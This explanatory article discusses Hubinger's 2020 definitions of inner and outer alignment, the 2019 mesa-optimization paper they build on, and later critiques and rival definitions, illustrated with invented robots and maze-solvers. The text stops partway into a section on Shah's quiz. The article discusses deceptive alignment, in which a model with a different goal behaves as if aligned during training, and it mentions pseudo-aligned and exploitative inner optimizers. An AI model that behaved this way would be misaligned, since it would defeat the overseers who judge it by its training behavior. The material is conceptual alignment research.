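# Hubinger's 2020 definitions of inner and outer alignment, and the case for precise terms in alignment research

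## Why a trained system's goal needed its own vocabulary

Inner alignment and outer alignment are terms from AI alignment, the field that works on making AI systems pursue what people want from them. Outer alignment concerns whether engineers train a system toward the right goal. Inner alignment concerns whether the system ends up with that goal or with another one that happened to earn good scores during training. The terms came into use in 2019, and within a year and a half researchers were using them in conflicting ways. Hubinger (2020) tried to end the confusion with seven linked definitions in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, posted on 9 November 2020 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers in the field publish and argue.

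Evan Hubinger was then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He now leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

### What training fixes and what it leaves open

To train a neural network, engineers choose a network whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, its parameters, and a way to score that behavior, but they do not write the network's instructions or its goal. The score may be the error in the network's predictions or the reward it collects while acting in some environment. A procedure called gradient descent then repeatedly samples the behavior and adjusts the parameters to improve the score on those samples, until the network does well. The loss or reward function behind the score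 is the base objective.

The base objective works as a filter that lets through any model that behaves well on the training cases, whatever the reason.

In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*, Hubinger described a common mistake. Because training picked the model's parameters for their low loss, people start to think of the model as trying to get a low loss. He called this the "does-the-right-thing abstraction" and said it was leaky. The training scores establish only that the model did well on the sampled cases. Many different internal goals would have earned the same scores, and so would many sets of habits with no goal. The differences can stay invisible until the model goes off-distribution, meaning into situations unlike those in its training.

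### The 2019 paper and its terms

Before 2019, people at MIRI discussed this worry under the name "optimization daemons". Hubinger and several others took it up at a summer program there and wrote a long theoretical paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019). They wanted to retire the old name, partly because it suggested a creature, and replaced it with a set of new terms.

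They start by defining an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of options (outputs, plans, strategies) for those that score high on some objective, which the system itself explicitly represents. Whether a system qualifies depends on its internal algorithm. The person who designed the bottle cap was an optimizer, but the cap itself is not, because it keeps water in a bottle without running any search.

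Gradient descent fits the definition of an optimizer, since it searches through possible parameters for ones that score well. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer. Most of the models it produces may not be optimizers themselves. An image classifier, for example, generally does not search for anything. But a network could learn to run a planning algorithm, predicting the results of several courses of action and picking the one it rates best. Such a model is a mesa-optimizer. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", one level below instead of one above.) Hubinger and colleagues warn against picturing the mesa-optimizer as a little agent that forms inside the network, because it is the network itself.

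A mesa-objective is the objective that a mesa-optimizer optimizes for. It is whatever objective the base optimizer found that gave good performance in training, rather than one a programmer specified.

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an illustration. To a first approximation, natural selection is a base optimizer whose base objective is genetic fitness. Most of the organisms it produces, such as plants, carry out inherited routines without pursuing goals. Humans, however, plan toward goals of their own. Few people care how common their genes are in the population, and some decide not to have children, which is very bad for their genetic fitness. Hubinger and colleagues call this an evocative analogy that will not survive close scrutiny. They treat it as proof that a mismatch can happen, not as evidence that gradient descent will produce one.

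The paper's third objective, on which the 2020 definitions depend heavily, is the behavioral objective. Informally, this is what a system appears to be pursuing, judging by its behavior. The stricter definition uses inverse reinforcement learning, which works out what reward an observed behavior would be earning, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds behavior that earns a given reward. The behavioral objective is then whatever a perfect version of the inverse procedure would recover, an idea taken from earlier work by Jan Leike and colleagues.

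Arguably everything has a behavioral objective, even a bottle cap. One can always write down the objective "1 if the system does exactly what it does, 0 otherwise", and any object scores perfectly on it. For a bottle cap, this uninformative objective is about all there is to find. A mesa-optimizer's behavioral objective should be more informative, because a search toward some end tends to produce a pattern in the system's behavior.

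The base objective shapes the model during training, but once training is over, the model's outputs no longer depend on it. The mesa-objective, if the model has one, then drives the model's behavior and so determines the behavioral objective that an observer would infer.

### Two gaps

Hubinger and colleagues used these terms to distinguish two problems. The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend. The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. They called the second problem "inner" because its gap lies entirely within the machine learning system, and the first "outer" because its gap lies between the system and the people outside it.

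"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a mesa-optimizer robustly aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective across a wide range of situations, and pseudo-aligned if the two agree on the training data but differ elsewhere. In the worst kind of pseudo-alignment, which the paper names deceptive alignment, a model has a different objective but is capable enough to behave as if it were aligned during training.

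Inner alignment in this sense is a problem only if mesa-optimizers arise. If engineers could reliably prevent them, there would be no mesa-objective that could differ from the base objective. "Risks from Learned Optimization" therefore acknowledges that solving inner alignment might be unnecessary for building safe and capable systems. If mesa-optimizers do arise, engineers need to solve both outer and inner alignment, since even a perfect base objective doesn't help when the model is optimizing for a different one.

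The terms could confuse even careful readers. One early commenter on the online version expected outer alignment to mean alignment between the behavioral objective and the programmers' goal, which would have made inner alignment a component of outer alignment. One of the authors replied that they had chosen the definition deliberately, because they wanted "outer alignment" to describe the alignment problem as people had often imagined it, where the whole difficulty is specifying a good set of goals.

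### Why the definition looked inside the model

In February 2021, Hubinger defended the decision not to define these terms by behavior. He was speaking on AXRP, a podcast in which the researcher Daniel Filan interviews people who work on AI risk. A behavioral definition would have been simpler, since it would count any system as an optimizer if it acts as though it wants something.

Filan reasonably suggested to Hubinger that behavior would be easier to reason about than internals, since gradient descent mostly selects on behavior and nobody could say much about the insides of neural networks. Hubinger agreed about the selection but saw it as a reason to think about internals. Two models can behave identically on every training case, one by searching for ways to achieve an objective and the other by following rules of thumb, so training scores cannot distinguish them, yet they may behave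 quite differently in new situations. Which kind of model training produces depends on the training process's biases, such as one toward simpler algorithms, and estimating the result requires knowing what an optimizer looks like on the inside.

That is a decent reason, since the authors wanted to find out how likely training is to produce optimizers at all. But a model that runs on rules of thumb has no mesa-objective, so by the 2019 wording it cannot have an inner alignment problem, however badly it goes astray. Many people who worried about models going astray were not particularly committed to the idea that those models would use internal search.

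### One term, two problems

By late 2020, researchers used "inner alignment" in two ways. Some kept the 2019 definition, the problem of a gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. Others used the term for the problem of a system's abilities carrying over to new situations while its goal does not, whether or not the system contains a search process.

Both meanings have a root in the original paper. When Hubinger and colleagues explain why pseudo-alignment is dangerous, they describe a system whose "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not." They were talking about mesa-optimizers, but the phrase is vivid and makes sense without the paper's other terms, so a reader could easily use it without the idea of a mesa-optimizer. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked with Hubinger at OpenAI, explained inner alignment roughly as the problem that training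 might select a policy that does well on the training cases but has values that lead it, in certain new situations, to do something its makers did not want.

Hubinger's own usage also varied. When someone on the forum asked how inner alignment differs from robustness, meaning whether a system keeps performing well off-distribution, he answered that inner alignment is one kind of robustness problem but certainly not the only kind. He first explained it with the paper's definition, which concerns the objective a learned search algorithm searches for, not its competence. He then said the questioner's own framing, which separated robust competence from robust intent, was also fairly reasonable. He illustrated that framing with his maze example, which he recommended because it works even for agents that are not obviously running a search.

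In the example, as Hubinger later told it on AXRP, engineers train a model on small mazes and reward it for reaching the end, where they always place a green arrow. Then they put it in larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. The model may get lost, in which case its abilities have failed to carry over. It may go to the end of the maze, as intended. Or it may navigate the larger maze skillfully but go to the arrow. In the small mazes, nobody could have distinguished a model seeking the arrow from one seeking the end, because both would always go to the same spot.

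Suppose a model goes to the arrow by following rules of thumb. This is a failure of inner alignment on the broad meaning, but not on the 2019 wording, because the model has no mesa-objective to be misaligned. Two researchers could agree on every fact about this model and still contradict each other about what was wrong with it. The disagreement would also affect their plans. Stopping mesa-optimizers from forming would solve inner alignment as the paper defines it, but this model would still go to the arrow.

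The same inconsistency appears in the Future of Life Institute interview. Hubinger introduces inner alignment as the robustness problem that arises when a model is itself an optimizer, which is the narrow meaning. A few minutes later, contrasting it with outer alignment, he says it is about aligning the model with the loss function. That is fine as shorthand, but a listener who remembered only that description would be left with the broad meaning.

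Hubinger told AXRP that he and his coauthors had set out to create a lot of terminology, and that they had added a glossary, unusual for a machine learning paper, so that anyone could check what a word meant in that text. He also said that terms evolve and that others might come to use these ones differently. Despite the glossary, by the time Hubinger wrote *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, he had seen "a lot of confusion recently" over how to define both inner and outer alignment, and he linked to examples, including one about where deceptive alignment belongs.

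### The borrowed term: intent alignment

The 2020 post also used vocabulary from Christiano. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) had proposed that an AI is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. He called this simply "alignment" at the time, but the name that stuck was "intent alignment", which he used himself on AXRP (2021).

Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what the boss wants. Such an assistant may still misunderstand an instruction, miss a side effect, or know too little about the boss's tastes. An assistant who buys apples for a boss who prefers oranges is still aligned if the motive was to get what the boss wants. Knowing more would make the assistant better at the job, but not more aligned. Christiano applies the same reasoning to much larger errors, and says an aligned assistant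 could even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

Christiano called the definition "extremely imprecise" and could not say exactly what it means for an AI system to have a motive. He did reject the idea that a system's motive is just the objective that training optimized it for. Evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, he argued, but it is wrong to conclude that humans are trying to maximize it. The 2019 paper made the same comparison a year later.

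Hubinger had interned with Christiano at OpenAI, and in the 2020 interview he placed himself in Christiano's camp. He said the aim was to produce systems that are trying to do what people want, and that inner and outer alignment were the two big components of that. A few months later, he kept the term "intent alignment" but changed the test for it. In the November post, intent alignment depends on whether humans would find anything bad or dangerous in the optimal policy for an agent's behavioral objective, meaning the way of acting that would score best on that objective. Christiano's assistant, who buys the wrong fruit, passes Christiano's test on motive alone. To apply Hubinger's test, one must first decide whether the trip to the shop reveals an objective of buying apples or of getting the boss what the boss likes.

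## The seven definitions and whether they fit together

Hubinger organized *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* around a diagram of problems joined by arrows. Each arrow is an implication: anyone who solves the problems at its tail should thereby have solved the problem at its head. He chose the definitions so that the arrows would hold, which makes them testable. After he had edited them in response to readers' comments, they came to this:

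| Term | Property of | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Impact alignment | An agent | It takes no actions that humans would judge bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. |
| Intent alignment | An agent | For its behavioral objective, the optimal policy is impact aligned with humans. |
| Outer alignment | An objective function | In the limit of perfect training and infinite data, every model that performs optimally on it is intent aligned. |
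| Robustness | An agent | It performs well on its base objective even in deployment or off-distribution. |
| Objective robustness | An agent | The optimal policy for its behavioral objective is impact aligned with its base objective. |
| Capability robustness | An agent | It performs well on its behavioral objective even in deployment or off-distribution. |
| Inner alignment | A mesa-optimizer | The optimal policy for its mesa-objective is impact aligned with its base objective. |

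The phrase "optimal policy" is there to set an agent's mistakes aside.

The main diagram has three implications:

- Inner alignment → objective robustness
- Outer alignment and objective robustness → intent alignment
- Intent alignment and capability robustness → impact alignment

The arrows between the definitions are one-way implications. A model that does no internal search can be objective robust, but it can't be inner aligned, because that term applies only to mesa-optimizers. Engineers who get objective robustness another way therefore don't need inner alignment. Outer and inner alignment together give intent alignment, but they don't guarantee impact alignment, because an agent with a good objective may still pursue it badly in unfamiliar situations.

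How much inner alignment covers depends on what counts as a mesa-optimizer. One commenter asked whether Hubinger meant literal search or the looser sense in which a human is an optimizer. He meant a mechanism that implements search. He would probably count humans, though not as central examples. He probably wouldn't count a "bag of heuristics" unless the heuristics guide some planning process. Hubinger uses a separate term, objective robustness, for the broader meaning of "inner alignment".

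Hubinger classifies deceptive alignment by elimination. A deceptive model is trying to do the wrong thing, so its capability robustness isn't at fault, and he had argued elsewhere that deception is never an outer alignment problem. That makes it a failure of objective robustness and, if deception requires mesa-optimization, of inner alignment specifically. Training a model to maximize paperclips, by contrast, is a failure of outer alignment, since that objective remains bad however much data is used in training.

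A second diagram groups the same definitions around robustness. In it, objective robustness and capability robustness together give robustness, which combines with outer alignment to give impact alignment.

### Three robots

To illustrate the differences, suppose engineers train a robot to bring boxes to a loading dock, and the dock is by a window in every training room. They then put the robot to work in ten rooms. The dock is by the window in six of them and somewhere else in the other four, which have an unfamiliar layout.

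Robot A carries its box to the window in all ten rooms. Robot B heads for the dock every time but gets lost in the four unfamiliar rooms. Each delivers 6 boxes out of 10, so they are equally good by the base objective, and neither is robust. Robot A lacks objective robustness because it competently pursues the wrong goal, while Robot B lacks capability robustness because it has the right goal but can't always find its way. The engineers would want to know which robot they had, because better navigation would fix only Robot B.

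Robot C reaches the dock in all ten rooms, but the docks are also emergency exits, and every box it delivers blocks one. The owner should never have wanted boxes there. Robot C did exactly what it was rewarded for, so this is an outer alignment failure.

If a misplaced box bothers nobody, Robots A and B are both impact aligned despite their faults. This is consistent with the diagram, which gives sufficient conditions for good behavior, because a system can also behave well by luck without meeting them.

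### From inner alignment to objective robustness

Hubinger argues for the first arrow on the grounds that a mesa-optimizer's behavioral objective should match its mesa-objective. So if the mesa-objective is aligned with the base objective, the behavioral objective should be too.

The weak point is the phrase "should match". Suppose Robot B contains a planner that searches for routes to the dock. Its mesa-objective is then the right one, so it is inner aligned. But suppose its faulty map always leads it into a corner in the four unfamiliar rooms. Someone who inferred its objective from its behavior might well conclude that it aims for corners in such rooms. On that reading, Robot B is inner aligned but not objective robust, so the arrow between the two properties fails.

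Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who reworked the diagram in July 2021, identified the missing premise, which is that the agent must be capable enough for its behavior to match its mesa-objective even off-distribution. Capability appears in the diagram only at the last step to impact alignment, but the first step of the argument already depends on it.

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, doubted that the arrow connects two separate things. He suggested treating the human designer as the base optimizer, which would make objective robustness inner alignment between a person and a machine. Suppose a researcher who wants some objective L builds an agent to pursue it, and the agent ends up pursuing L′. From the researcher's position, the agent is a mesa-optimizer and its behavioral objective L′ is its mesa-objective. If the agent then builds a sub-agent that ends up pursuing L″,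 the same relation holds between the agent and the sub-agent.

Hubinger called this view valid but didn't find it helpful. He argued that gradient descent isn't an agent and isn't trying to do anything, so he saw little use in thinking of a model as its sub-agent. Harris answered that the scheme should also cover other optimizers, including ones that look like agents.

### From the base objective to human judgment

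The second arrow, from outer alignment and objective robustness to intent alignment, has the most complicated history, because readers found a problem in the definitions and the first fix created another.

Hubinger originally defined an agent as intent aligned if its behavioral objective was "aligned with humans". A commenter pointed out that he had explained what it means for an agent to be aligned, but not an objective. The commenter's example was a robot whose objective is to beat its opponent at chess. A weak robot would just look for good moves, but a much more powerful one with the same objective might work out how to drug the opponent's tea. It was unclear whether the objective counts as aligned because the weak robot is harmless, or misaligned because of what the powerful one would do.

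Hubinger first changed the definition so that an agent was intent aligned if its behavioral objective was outer aligned. The commenter noticed that this was circular, because the definition of outer alignment already relied on intent alignment. Hubinger kept the definition of outer alignment and rewrote intent alignment in terms of the optimal policy. This removed the circularity and also seems to settle the chess case. If the best way to win involves the tea, even the weak robot is not intent aligned, though it never does any harm.

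The commenter also suggested defining what it means for a policy to be aligned with humans. This is easy to do, since a policy can be called aligned if an agent that carried it out would be aligned. But the definitions of objective robustness and inner alignment use a different phrase, "impact aligned with the base objective", which Hubinger never defines. Its meaning isn't obvious, because a reward function only returns a number and can't judge an action to be dangerous as humans can.

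The phrase has two natural readings, and the arrow holds on only one of them. Let *r* be the base objective, *b* the agent's behavioral objective, and π the optimal policy for *b*. Outer alignment guarantees that any model optimal on *r* is intent aligned. Objective robustness guarantees that π is impact aligned with *r*. The conclusion should be that π is harmless to humans.

On the strict reading, "impact aligned with *r*" means optimal on *r*. A model that follows π is then optimal on *r*, so outer alignment applies and the model is intent aligned. If an observer of π would infer *b* again, π is the optimal policy for the model's behavioral objective, and π is harmless. The argument works, but the strict reading makes objective robustness a severe requirement, because whatever is best by the agent's objective must also be exactly best by the base objective.

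The loose reading stays closer to the definition of impact alignment, requiring only that π avoid actions that *r* scores as bad. On this reading the argument fails, because outer alignment covers only optimal models, and π may not be one.

A fourth invented robot, Robot D, shows how. Its reward is 10 points for each delivery, minus 1 point for knocking into a person. The best possible policy earns 10 points a trip and hits nobody, so we can suppose that the reward is outer aligned. But Robot D has learned to deliver boxes by the shortest path, even when someone is standing in the way. It hits someone on every trip and earns 9 points each time. That is close to the maximum, so Robot D is objective robust on the loose reading, even though its owner would call it dangerous.

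Demski objected to the reliance on optimal policies for much the same reason. He thought Hubinger's wording had advantages, such as not treating "aligned" as "equal", since people who want to drink coffee don't need a robot that wants to drink coffee. But he argued that testing the optimal policy is necessary but not sufficient. Nobody expects training to find the optimal policy, so the alignment isn't good enough if some policies that score almost as well are severely misaligned.

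This is probably the most practical objection. Real training produces models like Robot D, which score well but not perfectly, and outer alignment as Hubinger defines it guarantees nothing about them. Robot D is also a problem for the second diagram. If 9 points out of 10 counts as performing well, Robot D is robust and its reward is outer aligned, but the robot isn't impact aligned.

### Infinite data and the memorizing model

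Another group of objections concerned the words "perfect training and infinite data" in the definition of outer alignment. A commenter asked which distribution the infinite data comes from. Hubinger's explanation was that the model has optimal loss on every data point it ever encounters. For reinforcement learning, he asked that it follow the optimal policy on the actual Markov decision process it experiences. (A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical picture of an agent's environment: a set of states, with rules for how each action leads from one state to the next.)

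Any model encounters only finitely many data points, so it could score perfectly by memorizing the answers. A commenter suggested that Hubinger must mean all the data the model *could* encounter. Hubinger replied that this condition was stronger than he needed and harder to define, since it depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. He needed only that the model answer optimally on every input it is actually given.

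Another reader thought this did not solve the problem, because memorization is always one way to reach a perfect score, and outer alignment requires *all* optimal models to be intent aligned. If a memorizing model is never intent aligned, no objective can be outer aligned.

A robot that has stored one route for each of the ten rooms, and never enters an eleventh, delivers every box. It may never do anything wrong, so it is fine if judged by its actions alone. Intent alignment, though, is about the optimal policy for the robot's behavioral objective, and a list of ten routes gives very little indication of what that objective is. Hubinger can avoid the conclusion that outer alignment is impossible only by saying what a memorizing model's objective would be, which the definitions don't do.

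When asked whether the relevant experience was training or deployment, Hubinger said deployment. He wasn't worried about the world changing over time, since one can treat the changes as part of a more abstract state. He was more concerned that the original reward function might not be well defined over the whole world. For example, a reward for delivering boxes to a dock may have no sensible value in a building without a dock. He conceded that in such cases outer alignment "starts breaking down as a concept".

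### From a good objective to good actions

The final arrow runs from intent alignment and capability robustness to impact alignment. Hubinger reasons that an intent aligned model has a behavioral objective that is good for humans, and that a capability robust model pursues its objective effectively even off-distribution, so a model with both properties will always take aligned actions.

An agent can be intent aligned and capability robust without being impact aligned. Intent alignment concerns what an agent would do if it made no mistakes. Capability robustness means that the agent performs well, which it can do while making a few mistakes, or one enormous mistake. For example, a robot might deliver its box correctly in 9,999 rooms out of 10,000, but drop it down a stairwell onto somebody in the last one. The robot has a good objective and an excellent record, but it is not impact aligned.

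A later reviewer of the post made this point with the example of an AI researcher who means well but is unwittingly building a dangerous AI. The researcher seems to be intent aligned, yet the outcome is catastrophic. Hubinger's arrow therefore implies that the researcher lacks capability robustness, but the reviewer could not see how. One can answer that "performs well" rules out catastrophic errors, but then capability robustness already includes much of what the arrow was supposed to establish.

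The reviewer also asked how well any agent could do off-distribution. The "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning imply, roughly, that no learner does well across all conceivable situations, so the definition needs some limit on which situations count. The reviewer guessed that Hubinger might have had in mind an agent that keeps learning while in use, or one that recognizes unfamiliar situations and fails gracefully.

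The reviewer generally advised introducing mathematical notation and making the concepts precise in at least one very simple toy model. Readers often told the reviewer that the dense mathematics in their own articles made them hard to read, but the reviewer found the lack of mathematics harder. The advice was good, because even the few symbols used above for the second arrow show that "impact aligned with the base objective" needs a definition. This is easy to miss in prose because the phrase sounds so much like one already explained.

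### Whether an agent can fail at its own objective

The most damaging objection concerns the behavioral objective, on which four of the seven definitions depend directly or through another term. Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco raised it in June 2021 while studying trained agents that competently pursue the wrong goal. Capability robustness requires that an agent perform well on its behavioral objective, which is whatever objective perfect inverse reinforcement learning recovers from its behavior. If that procedure assumes the behavior is optimal, it will always return an objective on which the agent scores perfectly, so no agent could lack capability robustness.

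An observer watches Robot B in all ten rooms and wants an objective that explains everything it did. "Bring the box to the dock" explains its behavior in only six rooms. "Bring the box to the dock in these six rooms, and wander about in those four" explains its behavior in all ten. By the second objective, Robot B has made no mistakes, so it is capability robust and its fault is having the wrong objective, which was supposed to be Robot A's fault. If objectives are assigned this way, the distinction between the two robots disappears, and every failure of robustness becomes a failure of objective robustness.

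Koch and Langosco added that measuring capability against the base objective wouldn't help. An incapable model would then trivially have a behavioral objective different from the base objective, so its failure would again count as a failure of objective robustness. They also pointed out that anyone with the infinite data needed for perfect inference would already know what the model does in every situation, and so could tell whether it was safe without using the concept of alignment.

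Koch and Langosco considered an inference procedure that would treat Robot B's wandering as a mistake. Correcting for an agent's errors would come closer to what the agent is trying to do, and an agent could then fail at its own objective. But the definitions give no rule for telling an error from a strange preference. Using only a limited set of observations, such as behavior in training, doesn't solve the problem either, since "go to the window" and "go to the dock" fit that behavior equally well.

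Harris raised a related difficulty. Suppose an observer of Robot A's training concludes that its objective is to reach the dock, then moves it to the new rooms, where it does badly at reaching docks. This looks like a failure of capability, but reaching docks was never the robot's objective. Harris therefore supported Demski's proposal in *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* (2021) to replace capability robustness with "inner robustness", meaning good performance on the *mesa*-objective even off-distribution.

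To define the mesa-objective, Harris imagined an experimenter who can put the agent in every possible environment and record what it does. He cited a proof that such an experimenter can recover a reward function that is unique apart from its zero point and scale. As Harris noted, the proof assumes that the states and actions are finite in number and the same in every environment, and that the agent's policy is optimal. The last condition matters most here, because an experimenter who assumes that Robot B acts optimally will mistake its wandering for a preference, however many rooms the robot visits.

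To show that Robot B was lost, we would have to look inside it and find a search for the dock that went wrong. If it runs on rules of thumb instead, it has no mesa-objective, and Hubinger's definitions don't determine whether it failed to reach the dock or succeeded at wandering.

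## Competing meanings of inner alignment

Three meanings of "inner alignment" stayed in use after *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* came out in 2020. In June 2021, Koch and Langosco named two of them the objective-focused and generalization-focused approaches. Rauno Arike added a third, the optimization-focused approach, in May 2022, in an entry for a contest in explaining existing research.

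### Objective-focused: the model has the right goal

As Hubinger defines the term, a mesa-optimizer is inner aligned if its mesa-objective fits the base objective. Koch and Langosco suggested that this approach grew out of an old worry that a very intelligent agent might have goals different from ours. If that is the danger, it makes sense to specify the right goal and then make sure the model adopts it.

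The best argument for this meaning is that knowing a model's goal helps to predict its behavior. Someone who knew that a model was searching for green arrows could predict what it would do in a new maze. The meaning also separates deliberate harm from accidents. In 2020, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo classified bad behavior as an outer alignment problem if the training reward would have scored it highly, and as an inner alignment problem if a mesa-optimizer chose it deliberately to further its goals. Under his scheme, any other bad behavior is a robustness problem and has nothing to do with alignment.

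All this depends on models having such goals. Koch and Langosco thought that powerful systems might instead run on a complicated mix of heuristics, in which case talking about objectives would not help much in predicting their behavior.

### Generalization-focused: the model behaves acceptably in new situations

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, preferred to define both terms by behavior. By his definition, an objective is outer aligned if it rewards the behavior people want on the training distribution, the range of situations that training covers. Inner alignment means that the model behaves acceptably outside that range, whatever its internal workings. In one version of the scheme, outer alignment makes the system useful and inner alignment makes it safe.

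The main argument for this meaning is that an objective's scores for situations that never come up in training don't affect the trained model. Hubinger's outer alignment covers such situations anyway because it assumes infinite data, while Shah's covers only what engineers can check. Shah's inner alignment also applies equally to a scheming planner and to a model whose learned habits fail badly in a new situation, and anyone worried about catastrophe should care about both.

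Shah illustrated the difference with a small grid world in which a reward function gives 100 points for stepping on lava. Suppose the training worlds contain no lava, and the trained agent later walks into some. Hubinger would call this an outer alignment failure, because the reward function wrongly rewards stepping on lava. Shah would call it an inner alignment failure, because the reward function was fine on the training distribution. The two terms have to come from the same scheme, because under Shah's definition of outer alignment and Hubinger's definition of inner alignment, this would be neither kind of failure. The reward function worked in training, and the agent is doing what earns reward.

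The weak point is that Shah did not define "acceptably". This approach doesn't draw a sharp line between failures of ability and failures of goal either, so Koch and Langosco proposed treating the two as ends of a spectrum.

### Optimization-focused: training was cut short or outwitted

John Wentworth (2020), in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, started from a broader idea of outer alignment. For Wentworth, it covered the training environment as well as the objective: every system that performs well in training should also perform well in use. Let π* be the policy that maximizes expected total reward over the training distribution, and suppose that training instead delivers a policy π containing a malicious inner optimizer. There are two possibilities:

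- π scores as well as π*. Then a policy can be optimal in training and still be harmful, so outer alignment has failed.
- π scores worse than π*. Then the training process missed a better policy, so it did not fully optimize.

It follows that if outer alignment holds, inner alignment failures can come only from imperfect optimization. Wentworth used examples from evolution. Birth control did not exist in the ancestral environment, so wanting it did not reduce how many offspring our ancestors had, and Wentworth called its effect today an outer alignment failure. Masturbation was available then and presumably wasted a little effort, but evolution did not remove it. Wentworth called that a true inner alignment failure. A more worrying case is a gene that exploits a flaw in the search process itself. It biases which of a parent's genes the offspring inherit, so it spreads even while it harms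 the organism.

The argument for this meaning is that it identifies a separate engineering problem, how to build training algorithms that an inner optimizer can't exploit. This problem matters in practice because real training uses gradient descent, which doesn't check every possible model.

Ngo replied that no training environment is identical to the real world, so if every failure caused by the difference counts as outer misalignment, then in practice nearly every failure will. Wentworth answered that the environments need not match, as long as the system can cope with the differences that matter. Ngo pointed out that in almost all plausible disaster scenarios an AI gains access to capabilities it did not have in training, whereas masturbation was an option in both environments. He also objected that Wentworth's usage was not the common one, quoting Christiano, Hubinger and Vladimir Mikulik,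 one of Hubinger's 2019 coauthors.

Wentworth said the argument did not depend on the term "inner alignment", which could be replaced with "silly beans". But it did depend on a definition of outer alignment that Wentworth had attributed to Hubinger. Hubinger explained in the comments that he had meant optimal behavior over all data, and that he took outer alignment to concern only the objective function.

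Wentworth later added an update saying that, with the others' definitions, the argument becomes that outer alignment, no generalization error and full optimization together imply alignment. This is correct, but most of what worried Ngo now falls under "no generalization error". The remaining point is that models can generalize badly whether or not they contain an optimizer.

### One maze-solver, five cases

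Arike compared the three meanings using the example of a model trained to find the exit of a maze. In all five cases, the base objective is the right one.

In the first case, the model learns that objective. In the second, every training maze has a green cell immediately to the left of the exit, and some have other green cells elsewhere. The model learns to find a green cell, step right and, if that doesn't get it out, look for another. The mazes it is used on after training have the same feature, so it always gets out and nobody notices that it isn't looking for exits.

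In the third case, some of the mazes in deployment have no green cell by the exit, and the model searches forever in those mazes. In the fourth, training already included such mazes, but the engineers decided the model was good enough and stopped training before it had unlearned the habit of searching for a green cell.

The fifth case has no mesa-optimizer. A model that can copy itself always splits into as many copies as it can, until one happens to reach the exit. This works in small mazes, but in a much larger one the model runs out of copies.

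| Maze case | Inner alignment failure? Objective-focused | Generalization-focused | Optimization-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model seeks the exit | No | No | No |
| 2. Green cell always beside the exit | No | No | No |
| 3. Green cell sometimes missing, but only in use | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4. Green cell sometimes missing in training too | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| 5. Self-copying model without a search | No | Yes | No |

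Arike was unsure how Shah would judge the fourth case, because the model performs no worse in deployment than in training. The "yes" in the fifth case is also debatable. Arike thought the model would look as if it wanted to copy itself, but one could as easily say that it was trying to escape and lacked the means. Robot B's wandering was hard to classify for the same reason.

The second, third and fourth cases involve the same model in different mazes. This is a little awkward for the objective-focused meaning, since a mesa-objective is supposed to be a fact about the model. A strict reader of Hubinger could say that the green-cell seeker is misaligned in the second case too, and that its makers are lucky with their mazes.

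### Demski's attempt to join the approaches

In July 2021, Demski tried to combine the objective-focused and generalization-focused approaches in one framework. He first proposed, in *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, defining intent alignment by the mesa-objective instead of the behavioral objective. An agent would be intent aligned if the optimal policy for the goal it was actually searching for would be good for humans. He thought this was closer to what "intent" means, because a behavioral objective depends on what a system does, which makes intent alignment hard to distinguish from impact alignment. Inner and outer alignment would also form a simple pair, without objective robustness to explain in between. Demski dreaded explaining Hubinger's version to beginners, and noticed that he kept thinking of inner and outer alignment as a pair anyway.

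The new intent alignment had to be combined with a different property to guarantee good behavior, so he wanted to replace capability robustness with inner robustness. Capability robustness means that a model is good at something, without specifying what, while inner robustness means that it is good at pursuing its mesa-objective. If Robot B contains a search for the dock and gets lost, it lacks inner robustness, whatever goal an observer might infer from its wandering. The disadvantage is that the term applies only to mesa-optimizers.

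One commenter objected that intent should not require a mesa-objective. Humans act on messy and competing motives, so under such a strict definition they might never count as doing anything intentionally.

Demski's second step was an "and-or graph", a diagram that shows which subgoals are enough when achieved together and where there is more than one way to reach the top. His graph has two routes to good behavior:

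- **Objective-focused:** Inner and outer alignment give intent alignment. Adding inner robustness gives good behavior.
- **Generalization-focused:** Objective robustness and capability robustness give robustness. Adding alignment on the training distribution gives good behavior.

He linked the counterparts on the two routes with looser arrows. For example, inner alignment roughly corresponds to objective robustness, provided the model has a mesa-objective and is capable enough to act on it. If one treats the counterparts as equivalent, both routes consist of an outer problem, an inner problem and a capability problem. The routes differ in whether they first group the inner problem with the outer problem or with the capability problem.

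The generalization-focused route had a gap because only the training data shapes the model, so something else has to make it generalize correctly. Demski considered filling the gap with inner alignment, but Shah didn't expect mesa-objectives to exist in the relevant sense. Shah preferred a mixture of methods: a better theory of neural networks, training on deliberately difficult cases, frequent retraining, and groups of models that act only when they all agree. Demski then weakened objective robustness on this route to mean that the behavioral objective "generalizes acceptably". The overall guarantee also became weaker, so that a system that meets it won't do anything terrible but may not robustly pursue what people want.

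The exercise led Demski to conclude that he had used "inner alignment" to mean objective robustness, and he thought it unfortunate that the name belonged to the narrower idea. He had noticed that when people talk about solving inner alignment, they often include building systems that never develop an inner optimizer. His graph had no place for this approach, because every subgoal on the objective-focused route requires a mesa-objective. He could have counted any system without a mesa-objective as inner aligned, but then many useless systems would qualify.

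### Shah's quiz

Around January 2023, Shah published the results of a quiz he had given to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. It had two scenarios, and the researchers had to say whether each was a case of outer or inner misalignment.

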